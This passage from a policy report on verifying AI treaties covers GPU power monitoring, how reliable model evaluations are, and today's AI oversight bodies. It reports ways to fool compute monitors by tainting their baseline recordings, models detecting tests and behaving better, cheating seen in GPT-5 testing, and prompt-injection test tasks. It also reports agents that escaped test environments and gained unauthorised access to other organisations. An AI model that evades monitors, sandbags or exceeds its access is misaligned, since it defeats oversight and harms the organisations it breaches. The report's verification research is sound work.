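Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead looked for anything that differed from the declared work, which requires no examples of cheating. In a day of recordings from one H200, the monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A single alarm gives only a very rough rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

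Kimpson's negative results are at least as useful. The monitor learns what is normal from recordings made on the operator's own chip. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm level was enough to make the monitor miss the best-disguised run. The added training raised no extra alarms, so inspectors would have seen nothing wrong. Inspectors would need to be present, or have some other control over the operator, when these recordings were made.

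Power readings are much weaker evidence of how much computation took place. Chips use different amounts of energy per operation depending on the number format and the data, and the operator controls both. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on the hidden work. Leaving out uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, it is

hidden share = declared share × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) / energy per hidden operation.

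Suppose declared work fills 60% of the machine's capacity and might use between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy per operation, while hidden work uses 0.8. The operator could then hide work that fills 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 30%, of capacity.

On Nvidia A100 chips, the researchers found a schedule that hid operations worth at least 41% of capacity. If the same share could be hidden on 10,000 H100s, a month's hidden work would total about 10^25 operations, the example threshold for declaring a training run. The measure counts operations rather than useful training, so it may overstate what a cheat could achieve. When inspectors could measure power and also rerun the declared work under matching conditions, with the tightest restrictions on the operator, the limit on hidden operations fell to 5.9%.

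A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than one on every chip. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, so the building's power use pulses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this pulse in simulated data. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise required roughly two to four times as much computation. That extra computation would be a useful deterrent if the result held at a real site. However, the method would also flag other equipment with a similar rhythm.

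### From a rack to a data centre

Two trials are testing several of these methods on real servers. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200s, with network taps and software that checks rerun answers while allowing for small rounding differences. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the protections, controls the test plan and is to publish its findings, including failures. This should produce more credible evidence than a firm's tests of its own product. Amodo's announcement of the two trials gives no results, but Kimpson's experiment used an H200 that Amodo hosts for outside researchers.

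| Method | Tested so far | What a large data centre would add |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Commercial chips | Thousands of linked chips, and an owner who may attack them |
| Location by delay | H100 demonstration, then commercial software | Landmark servers, and a search for chips that do not answer |
| Guarantee processor | Designs only | New chips that both sides trust |
| Traffic hashes and reruns | Software simulation, with a rack pilot under way | Every outside cable, and a search for hidden connections |
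| Power sensor on a chip | One H200, running a small model | Many models at once, and far more false alarms |
| Power meter on a building | Simulation | Real power data, including cooling and other equipment |

One rack of computers is enough to test whether a verification device works, how much it slows the computers, and whether a skilled attacker can fool it. These tests don't require a treaty, and a failure on one rack is strong evidence against using the same device on a thousand racks.

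A successful test on a rack is only weak evidence that a method will work in a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the gateway is the only way out of the building, which inspectors could confirm only by searching the building and then monitoring it. Kimpson's monitor needs trustworthy recordings of every kind of declared work, and a commercial site may run hundreds of models. Someone also has to measure the false-alarm rate on real customers' jobs, because a test programme is unlikely to reproduce their variety.

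Governments could get some of this access without an international agency by asking or requiring domestic companies to provide a site. They would probably offer their least sensitive buildings, as the United States did when it invited nuclear inspectors to practise in the 1960s. Home trials also leave out the other country's engineers, who are the people most likely to defeat the device. A joint trial at one data centre in each country would include them. Both governments would have to permit specified visits and measurements, but neither would have to accept a permanent right of inspection.

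## Experiments: how reliable model evaluations are

Even if inspectors could confirm which model every chip in a data centre was running, they would not know whether that model could help someone make a nerve agent. To verify a ban on dangerous capabilities, someone has to give the model tasks and look at the results, because the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

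### Why there is no kilogram of capability

Nuclear inspectors can check a plant's scales against a standard weight, and 8 kg of plutonium is the same amount in every country. AI evaluators have no such standard. The closest they have is the "time horizon", developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that in November 2026 the best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

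Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes people are not equal increases in its difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

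The figures also depend on which people METR timed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between individuals would shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. The 27-hour estimate could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The speed of progress is much more certain, since the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

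Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares measuring AI capability to measuring temperature. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one more point on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) may be a trivial or an enormous gain in capability. Benchmarks can still rank models, and a ranking might be enough for a treaty that forbids the release of any model that beats a named reference model on a stated test. Inspectors could tell which model did better but not how much more capable it was, so negotiators would struggle to set a sensible safety margin.

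### Four questions about any test

Before relying on a result, an inspector would need good answers to four questions:

- Does the test measure the danger?
- Do different testers get the same result?
- Does the model show its full ability?
- Is the tested model the one in use?

A bad answer to any of these four questions can make a passing evaluation result meaningless. The last is mostly an engineering problem, and the other three are mostly scientific.

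### High scores and real work

A model can do well on a test without being able to do the job the test is supposed to represent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reported that Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

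*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests that such gaps arise partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Similar gaps probably exist for dangerous work. A model that answers virology questions well may be of little use to someone whose cell cultures keep dying, so a benchmark could overstate the danger. It could also hide a large difference between two models with the same score.

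Researchers can also choose the wrong questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) registered its plan in public, then found that some of the test items did not measure a safety property. It kept them for comparison and added a different benchmark. A treaty that named a particular test would make such a mistake harder to correct.

### What governments found when they tested together

The best evidence on whether testers agree comes from government AI institutes. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network for this work, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network has published three joint tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second, which covered languages including Cantonese and Telugu.

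The third was the largest and tested agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out a task. Institutes from eight countries and the European Commission took part in 2025, as Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.

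Human markers passed a larger model, Model A, on an average of 46% of tasks, ranging from 33% to 57% across the languages. A smaller one, Model B, averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Each model attempted each of the 156 tasks only once per language, so chance alone could shift a result near 46% by about 8 percentage points either way. The results are therefore precise enough to show that Model A did better than Model B, but not to establish small differences between languages.

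A pass rate is also hard to interpret as a measure of danger. An agent failed if it sent the money, but also if it refused a harmless task because of the hidden instruction. The French institute concluded that testers should report each type of task separately.

The Farsi results could also make a model seem safer than it was. Model B handled sensitive information 8 points better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian testers found that the models often left harmful tasks half finished because they couldn't operate the translated tools. The testers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

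Marking was another source of disagreement. Human markers differed over whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Marks from two other AI models differed from the human marks on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one case, the models marked a request to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless.

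Even for the same English results, the Canadian account reports a 57% pass rate for Model A and the French account reports 60%. Leaving eight unclassifiable tasks out of the total would be enough to produce the difference. If a treaty had set the pass mark at 58%, whether Model A passed would have depended on how those tasks were counted.

The institutes were not fully independent of each other in these joint exercises. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks, while the others mostly translated tasks and marked results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found that in all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model.

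These exercises therefore show how much people in different countries agree about the same behaviour. They provide much less evidence on whether two institutes working independently from the start would reach the same result. The next step would be for two institutes to test the same model with their own methods and publish both results. Using institutes from rival countries would be an even better check, but China does not belong to the network, and the United States belongs but did not take part in the third test.

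### Getting a model to show its full ability

In the other half of the exercise, institutes from Britain, Australia and the European Union tested two open models on hacking puzzles, which require breaking into a system or cracking a code to find a hidden string of text. The puzzles came from Cybench, which has 40 of professional difficulty, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. The testers varied the prompts, tools and other settings, and normally gave each model ten attempts at each puzzle.

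| Test and prompt | Model E solved | Model F solved |
|---|---|---|
| Intercode, standard prompt | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Intercode, extra reasoning instructions | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| Intercode, step-by-step reasoning and an example | 62.8% | 50.8% |
| Cybench, standard prompt | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Cybench, step-by-step reasoning and an example | 10.0% | 7.7% |

The choice of test mattered far more than the prompt, whose effect was not statistically significant. Raising the limit on text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. When the testers took away one of the agents' tools, the agents usually worked around this, for example by starting the missing program from inside another one.

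This is fairly good news for inspectors, since a result that survives small changes in the set-up is easier to defend. But one setting, the randomness of the output, did matter. Increasing it cut Model E's average Intercode score by 39% and hardly affected Model F. (Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their closing summary.) They warn that stronger models might make better use of a larger budget.

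Single attempts can be very misleading. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others. A model with a 10% chance of solving a puzzle will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and one success may be all a hacker needs.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of a faulty test environment appeared in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. Not all of those faults caused the failures, but an inspector who overlooked them might have judged the models less capable than they were.

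*Safety Under Scaffolding* found larger effects from the set-up. It compared six leading models in four arrangements, using 60,112 observations. One arrangement splits a job into pieces, gives them to separate copies of a model and combines the answers. It made Anthropic's Opus more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear) by 16.8 percentage points, and Meta's Llama 4 less so by 18.8. The seismologists who overestimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests could correct their figures with one adjustment for the test site, but no single adjustment would work here because the direction of the error depends on the model.

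A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems can typically detect when someone is testing them, and that they behave better when they do. Seah and colleagues saw a few cases in which an agent remarked that its surroundings were simulated. More realistic tests might help, though METR is unsure whether testers can make them realistic enough.

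A related worry is that a model or its developer could deliberately lower the model's test results. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review suggested that GPT-5 was probably not holding back, though it also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. A rival state's answers to the same checklist would be much weaker evidence.

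### Certifying a test between rival states

Scher and Thiergart write that a rival could accept an evaluation only if inspectors are testing the right model, both sides can protect their secrets, and the test measures what it is meant to measure.

1. The two sides agree on the code for the test, and each checks it.
2. The developer loads the model, and the evaluator loads the questions, into a protected part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. It runs only the agreed code and is meant to keep each side from seeing the other's data.
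3. Using hardware attestation, inspectors compare a signed fingerprint of the tested model and its code with one from the data centre where the model is in use.

The last step matters because developers often change a model between outside testing and release. A strict comparison would fail after even the smallest change. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that developers also keep a secure record of each version, so that inspectors can see how much the released model differs from the tested one.

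There are simpler alternatives. Inspectors could watch the developer's staff run the test, or use a data centre that both sides trust. After release, they could repeat the test through the public service and see whether the model performs about as well. Intelligence agencies could also look for signs that a country was using a much stronger model than the one it had submitted. They might notice a surge in economic output but would find it much harder to detect a model used only for AI research or hacking.

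Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to develop.

| Method | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports its own results | Under 1 year | Provides very little assurance alone |
| Inspectors watch the test | Under 1 year | May expose secrets |
| Proof that the tested and deployed models match | 1–4 years | A state may be able to defeat the chip's security |
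| Estimating ability from a model's visible use | 1–3 years | Misses secret use |
| Proof that the model showed its full ability | 1–5 years | May be impossible for very advanced AI |

Some of this is now being tested. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations in cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). A willing company is much easier to work with than a state that may attack its own chips to cheat, but the pilot could still reveal practical problems.

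Certifying a test result does not make the test any better. If certification worked, the signed result would prove that a particular model had scored, say, 12% on a particular set of questions, but governments would still have to decide whether 12% was safe.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being informative when the best models pass nearly all of it. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. By February 2026 the best models could pass nearly all of even an expanded set, and METR had to design longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, a time horizon of 27 hours will grow to about 216 hours by the autumn of 2027.

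Longer tasks are expensive because people have to do them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and cost more than $1 million. At the same hourly rate, 50 tasks of 216 hours would take 21,600 hours and cost nearly $7 million. A modest agency could afford this, but the delay is a bigger problem. Each attempt would take a specialist more than five working weeks, during which the time horizon would grow by about a quarter.

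AI systems might eventually write evaluations, but they are not yet good at it. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a later account of work by its researchers Scher and Thiergart, says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. It adds that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed AI development. This is a reasonable argument for signing an agreement before the tests are ready, but only if inspectors can check the slowdown by other means, such as counting chips and measuring computation.

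### Is evaluation the least mature tool?

Inspectors who count chips know what they are counting and can estimate their error, but evaluators often cannot say how much a low score understates a model's true ability. Scher and Thiergart expect securing a test to involve mostly narrow technical problems, but they describe making the test effective as a long-term scientific project.

However, people already use evaluations to make decisions, unlike on-chip meters. Scher and Thiergart note that developers use them when deciding whether to continue developing or release a model. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

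Each view is right about a different use. Tests are much better at showing that a capability is present than that it is absent. If an agent breaks into a well-protected test system, and nobody leaked the answer, then it has that capability. But a model that fails a task 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 3%. At that rate, someone who tried 100 more times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This 3% limit holds only if the model was trying and the testers used the best available tools.

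Evaluation is already useful for showing that a model has a capability, but it is probably the least mature of the main tools when the aim is to show that a capability is absent. Environmental sampling has a similar asymmetry, since a country must explain a trace of undeclared plutonium, but a clean swab from one building does not show that the country has none elsewhere.

### What a power to order tests could achieve

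The power to order tests would already be useful to an agency if restrictions were triggered by what a test found. For example, an agreement might require a state to restrict any model that completes a specified hacking task. Inspectors could enforce that with existing methods, though they would miss some models. A rule requiring a state to prove its model harmless would need evidence that nobody can yet produce.

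An agency would need more than the right to run tests. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point about companies that have promised to admit outside evaluators. Testers need enough time and attempts, and sometimes the right to train the model further to see what it can be made to do. They also need to be able to report what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A state would presumably want to redact at least as much.

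The treaty should let a technical body choose the tests and replace them every few months, because ratifying an amendment could take longer than a benchmark stays useful. This would give the body considerable power, since a new test could suddenly put a country's best model over the treaty's limit. Governments would probably want a say in the choice. Some of the questions would have to stay secret to prevent developers from training for them, and because a good test of weapons knowledge may contain some of that knowledge.

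A pass should also expire, because people keep finding better prompts and tools. A model that failed a task in March may succeed in September, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Inspectors could retest a released model whenever a new method appeared, but to retest an unreleased one they would first have to learn that it existed, from chip records, intelligence or a whistleblower.

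## Field observation: what today's AI bodies can check and build

Several organisations already test advanced AI models or have a legal right to demand access to them. None of them checks compliance with a treaty, but some started with technical staff and others with legal powers. Britain's AI Security Institute has had technical staff since 2023 but has no legal powers. The European Commission gained strong powers in August 2026 and has a few dozen specialists to use them.

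| Body | What it can compel | People | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Free testing software, tests of leading models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing | A unit of the US standards agency | Tests of American and Chinese models |
| International network of government institutes | Nothing | Its members' own staff | Three joint tests |
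| European Commission's AI Office | Documents, access to models, safety measures, withdrawal from the market | About 40 working on AI safety | Requests for information |
| METR at Anthropic | Whatever the agreement allows | Six | Reports that Anthropic can partly redact |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Whatever the agreements allow | Four organisations | Agreements announced in November 2026 |

### Tools without powers

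Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is a research organisation inside a government department, with an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. It cannot order a company to hand over a model, but the leading developers voluntarily let it test their models, often before release.

The UK AI Security Institute's most useful product is probably Inspect, a program for running model tests that it released for free in 2024. AI companies and other governments' institutes now use it, though no treaty or law required them to. This is decent evidence that a body can set technical standards without power over anyone.

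The institute also gives ministers evidence that does not come from the companies. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) reported that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Narayan also listed the institute among the organisations whose AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions over the summer. An agency that tests dangerous models has to contain them, and if a model escaped from an international agency into a member state's network, the incident would be diplomatic as well as technical.

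After three years of useful work, the institute still has no legal powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Legal powers might also make companies less keen to invite testers, because the findings could lead to a penalty. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

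The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download, and in 2025 it published test results for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Rivals can therefore do a little checking of each other's models without a treaty, but not when a company keeps its best model private. American companies may have less choice than "voluntary" implies. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* calls the Trump administration's review of models before release "strident, if nominally 'voluntary'".

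The government institutes' joint body, formerly a network of AI safety institutes, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. The network is developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to measure it, which is mildly encouraging for an agency whose first job would be to build instruments.

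These bodies have mostly built tools for testing models with the developer's help. They have done much less work on counting chips or on tamper-resistant monitoring devices, because an institute that works with willing companies has little use for such devices. Britain funds its main work on secure hardware through a separate agency, ARIA. If governments want an agency to produce tools for checking a rival, they will have to give it that assignment explicitly.

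### Powers with a small staff

Christoph describes three steps the European Commission's AI Office can take. It can first demand documents from any company that provides a general-purpose AI model in the European Union. If the documents are not enough, or its scientific advisers raise an alert, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.

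The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. By the formula from the simplest inspection game, a 25% chance of detection would be enough to deter a company that stood to gain €3 billion by hiding a problem and lose €9 billion if caught. Fairly crude detection tools could therefore be enough with a penalty that large, but no treaty body could impose such a fine on a superpower.

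The AI Office has a small staff for this job. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, counts 40 people working on AI safety. By either count, the British institute has more than twice as many technical staff, but it has no powers. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to help.

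The Commission has nevertheless moved quickly by the standards of inspectorates:

- On 1 June it appointed a panel of 60 outside experts to advise on enforcement, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).
- On 10 August, eight days after its powers took effect, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* came into force. It covers how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses experts and how it protects confidential information.
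- On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, whose firm represents AI companies, had found its earlier supervision very cooperative.
- On 9 October the expert panel held a special meeting on loss of control over AI models and on whether models can still be monitored, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

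The first hard case arose from two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). By late November, the office was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the European Union and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

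The Commission was preparing formal investigations in early December but had not opened them. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that they could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after getting its three powers, it had used only the first in this case. This may be deliberate, since the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with companies as "a first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve.

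The public learned of both incidents because the companies disclosed them, and the Commission has no instrument that would have detected either. But once it knew, its powers allowed it to reject a vague answer and ask again, which required no special technology. The IAEA did much the same with North Korea in 1993, though it also had samples of its own.

The Commission's biggest problem may be legal, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but outside lawyers have questioned whether the law reaches that far. Legislators finished the Act in 2024, before anyone had seen an agent break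 out of a laboratory and hack another company. Negotiators who write a treaty's powers early will also have to guess where the danger will be, and should at least avoid exempting models that are still in testing.

Legal duties appear to create demand for verification tools. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that want stricter enforcement, wrote to European leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that the groups want the European Union to develop ways of verifying those declarations, including figures for compute and test results. Nobody would ask for an independent check on reported training compute if no law required companies to report it. However, campaigners' demand for such checks does not mean that working tools exist.

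### Guests with contracts, and promises with deadlines

Some outside evaluators have more access in practice than the Commission does. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

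OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. Delays matter more in AI than in most fields because models improve quickly. At METR's latest estimate of the trend, the length of task that models can complete grows by nearly half in two months.

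The comparison with bank examiners leaves out the main difference: a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot dismiss its examiners. Readers also cannot tell whether Anthropic had good reasons for heavily redacting METR's October assessment. But these arrangements look very good for building tools, because six people who can see how a leading company trains its models will learn more about what an inspector should measure than a much larger group of outside experts reading documents.

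Hungary has proposed a version with legal force, in which the European Union would place its own safety teams inside the leading companies. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*, Martino Lena (2026) considers access necessary but insufficient, because the companies still partly define what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. Lena would have the companies disclose those choices in a common public format but would not dictate them.

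Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to the American government, on 29 September 2026, before anyone had written the standards for judging those commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

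The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to apply. What they find in January might improve the standards, but with so little time, the standards seem more likely to describe what the companies already do.

### What a weak agency could build

Some governments want an international body, though their plans are still vague. In September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States, China and Britain were not among the original signatories.

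Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing a safety organisation with his foreign counterparts in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). By 3 December he was calling the need for the board urgent, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026). The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used to chair. That board coordinates financial regulators but cannot compel countries to do anything, so Canada may well be planning a weak agency.

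Such an agency could still help to develop verification tools by being a regular customer for them. The market lacks one because data-centre owners have no reason to buy a device that lets a foreign inspector watch them. The IAEA was such a customer for tamper-resistant cameras. An AI agency could publish a specification, promise to buy the first devices that met it, and tell firms such as Amodo which claims governments most want to check.

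It could also own a test site, where engineers from rival countries could attack each other's monitoring devices without anyone opening a sensitive data centre. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of 1,000 would cost about $31 million, plus the building and electricity. A cluster that size would be large enough to test network recorders and power meters on real training runs.

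Inspectors could train at the same site. Europe's shortage of qualified evaluators suggests that governments cannot hire an inspectorate in the year a treaty takes effect. Preparing the chemical weapons inspectorate took four years, even though the science taught to inspectors was already mature.

Neutral standards are the contribution with the most support from existing bodies, given the spread of Inspect and the network's joint tests. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari say that a neutral organisation's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that institutional inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. An AI agency that did the same would need good sensors more than a large travelling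 staff.

In the same data, treaties between two countries used institutional inspectors only about 5% of the time, compared with 47% for treaties among many countries. If the agreement that matters most is between the United States and China, the two would probably send their own inspectors. A global agency might then be most useful as a neutral laboratory that certifies the equipment.

### The case against founding one

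Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy doubts that an IAEA for AI is likely, because he thinks a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible to verify. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he cites the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users, and how fast dual-use technology spreads and becomes part of other systems. His argument is convincing for models small enough to run almost anywhere, but much less so for the largest training runs, where an agency could start.

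Wasil's more political doubt is that enforcement depends on the great powers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for extensive IAEA inspections, and the United States left it in 2018 after a change of president. But any agency would face this problem, however good its tools and whether the technology or the legal authority came first. An agency that only develops tools is somewhat less exposed, because its work can survive a political breakdown, as the seismology of the 1960s did. AI monitoring devices would become outdated faster, although the methods and test results might outlast them.

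False reassurance is a more serious danger, as the IAEA's experience in Iraq showed. A new AI agency might publish a cautious technical report that a minister then quotes as proof that everything is under control. A weak AI agency should leave judgements about cheating to governments, as the test-ban Preparatory Commission does. It should also publish how often each of its tools misses a violation and which disguises the tool failed to detect. Politicians could still misuse the results, but readers could check their claims against the published miss rates.

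Another worry is that the agency's first mandate will never be expanded. Governments took 26 years to widen the nuclear inspection rules of 1971, and no inspectorate has grown out of the Biological Weapons Convention's tiny support office. The growth of the IAEA's powers only partly eases this worry, because it mostly followed shocks. Governments that want to avoid strong inspections could also point to a weak AI agency as evidence that they have already acted. A fixed date for reviewing the mandate would help a little, though a government opposed to new powers could still block them at the review.

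An agency would also depend on the countries it might later inspect, because the best chips, models and engineers are mostly in the United States and China. The European Commission already has a milder form of this problem, since it has to judge companies partly by criteria that the companies wrote. The IAEA, by contrast, mostly inspected countries other than its main backer. An AI agency could reduce its dependence by owning its test site and practising on models that anyone can download. It would still know less than the leading companies about how they train their newest models, and money from smaller countries would not fix that without access.

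Pay looks like the easiest objection to answer, at least in theory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Even the lowest engineer figure is nearly four times the highest inspector figure. A group of governments could easily afford forty engineers at $1 million each, or $40 million a year, but their civil-service pay scales would make such salaries very awkward. The British institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff without matching the companies' pay, so some good people will accept less. An AI agency could also borrow experts from its member states, as the IAEA does.

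Keeping staff may be harder than hiring them. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits service to seven years. An AI inspector would probably leave sooner, quite possibly for a company the agency inspects, and would take what the agency had learned about that company's competitors. Inspectors who hope for such a job may also go easy on a future employer. The agency would need rules on where its staff could work next, but these would make recruiting harder.

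The speed of change in AI is in some ways an argument for a permanent agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A one-off research programme could finish a method for identifying nerve agents, but tools for checking AI would need people to keep revising them, whether or not a treaty exists yet.

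### Testing tools on a rival

All these bodies deal with companies that want customers, a good reputation or a licence to keep operating. Their experience shows whether a tool works and whether a law can make companies hand over documents, but very little about how a rival state would treat an inspector.

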